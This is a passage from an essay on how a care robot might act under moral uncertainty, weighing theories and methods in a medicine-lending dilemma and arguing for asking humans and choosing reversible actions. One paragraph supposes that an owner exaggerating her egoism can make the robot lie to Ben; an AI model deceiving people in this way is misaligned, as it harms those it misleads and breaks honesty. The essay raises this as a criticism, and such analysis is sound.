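$$0.4(a + b + d) + 0.1a = 0.5a + 0.4b + 0.4d$$

So the robot treats Ada's welfare as worth 25% more than anyone else's. This may be reasonable for a care robot, much as we expect a nurse to put their own patients first. But then the designer should state the 25% openly, so that Ben and Cleo can object to it, rather than present an ordinary preference for the customer as moral uncertainty.

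Owners would also have a reason to exaggerate their confidence in egoism, since anyone can claim it and the claim can turn the robot's decision in their favor. Suppose Ada claims 0.3 confidence in egoism, her confidence in the other three theories shrinks in proportion, and the penalty $c$ is 5. Keeping the dose now scores 1.72, compared with 1.47 for giving it and 1.24 for returning it, so the robot lies to Ben.

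Egoism's role is easier to defend in the insulin case. The program has one theory for Hal's welfare and another for Carla's, so each affected person is represented. A designer could do the same for Ada, Ben and Cleo. That would weigh everyone's interests, which utilitarianism already does in another way. Egoism probably shouldn't have a share of its own unless everyone affected gets the same treatment.

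### Stopping to ask a human

The methods disagree as much as the theories do. Following the most likely theory means giving Cleo the dose, while choosing the option most likely to be right means returning it. Expected choiceworthiness depends on a penalty that nobody knows how to measure, and variance voting depends on how many doors Ben has. A designer could assign confidence levels to the methods, but would then need another method to combine them.

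This suggests a rough test for when a machine should decide alone. The designer varies the doubtful numbers within a reasonable range, and if the answer stays the same, the robot acts. If the dose were worth 900 to Cleo, giving would win for any penalty below about 720, and few people would think a broken promise worse than that. With the original numbers the answer changes at $c = 5$, so the robot should ask. (Someone with an absolute view of promises would want it to ask in both cases.)

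Asking also lets the robot learn how much Ben needs the dose and whether he minds waiting another day. Utilitarianism already requires giving the dose to Cleo. If Ben agrees, Kant's rule and the divine command code no longer forbid it, leaving only the egoist rule against it.

Asking only Ada would give the decision to the person with the strongest reason to lie, because she gains most from keeping the medicine. The wording of the question matters too. If the robot asked "Shall I help Cleo?" without mentioning Ben, it would get a quick but useless answer. Liao and colleagues' program could help here, because when a dilemma remains it can present each side's recommendation with the arguments for it. Liao and colleagues also mention an off switch for the adviser, but it removes the moral limits and leaves the robot to pursue its ordinary task, with the dilemma unresolved.

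People can also decide some cases in advance. In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit use a search algorithm to estimate how much weight each reason must have had in cases whose correct verdicts are already known. If people agree that a robot may return a book late in order to call an ambulance, a medical emergency must outweigh that promise. The machine then applies the weights to new cases. Nobody has to trust a whole ethical theory, but somebody still has to decide the first cases, and whoever chooses those cases could influence the weights.

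A robot can't ask about everything. If it rang Ada 30 times a day, she would soon approve whatever it proposed without listening. Some decisions also can't wait. In the full insulin case, if the robot waits ten minutes for a reply, Hal has a 60% chance of dying.

The machine therefore needs something to do while it waits, preferably something a person can undo. Returning the medicine to Ben is easier to undo than giving it to Cleo, because Ben can lend it again but Cleo can't give back a dose she has swallowed. If nobody answers the phone, Ada's robot can take the medicine to Ben's door before midnight and ask him there.
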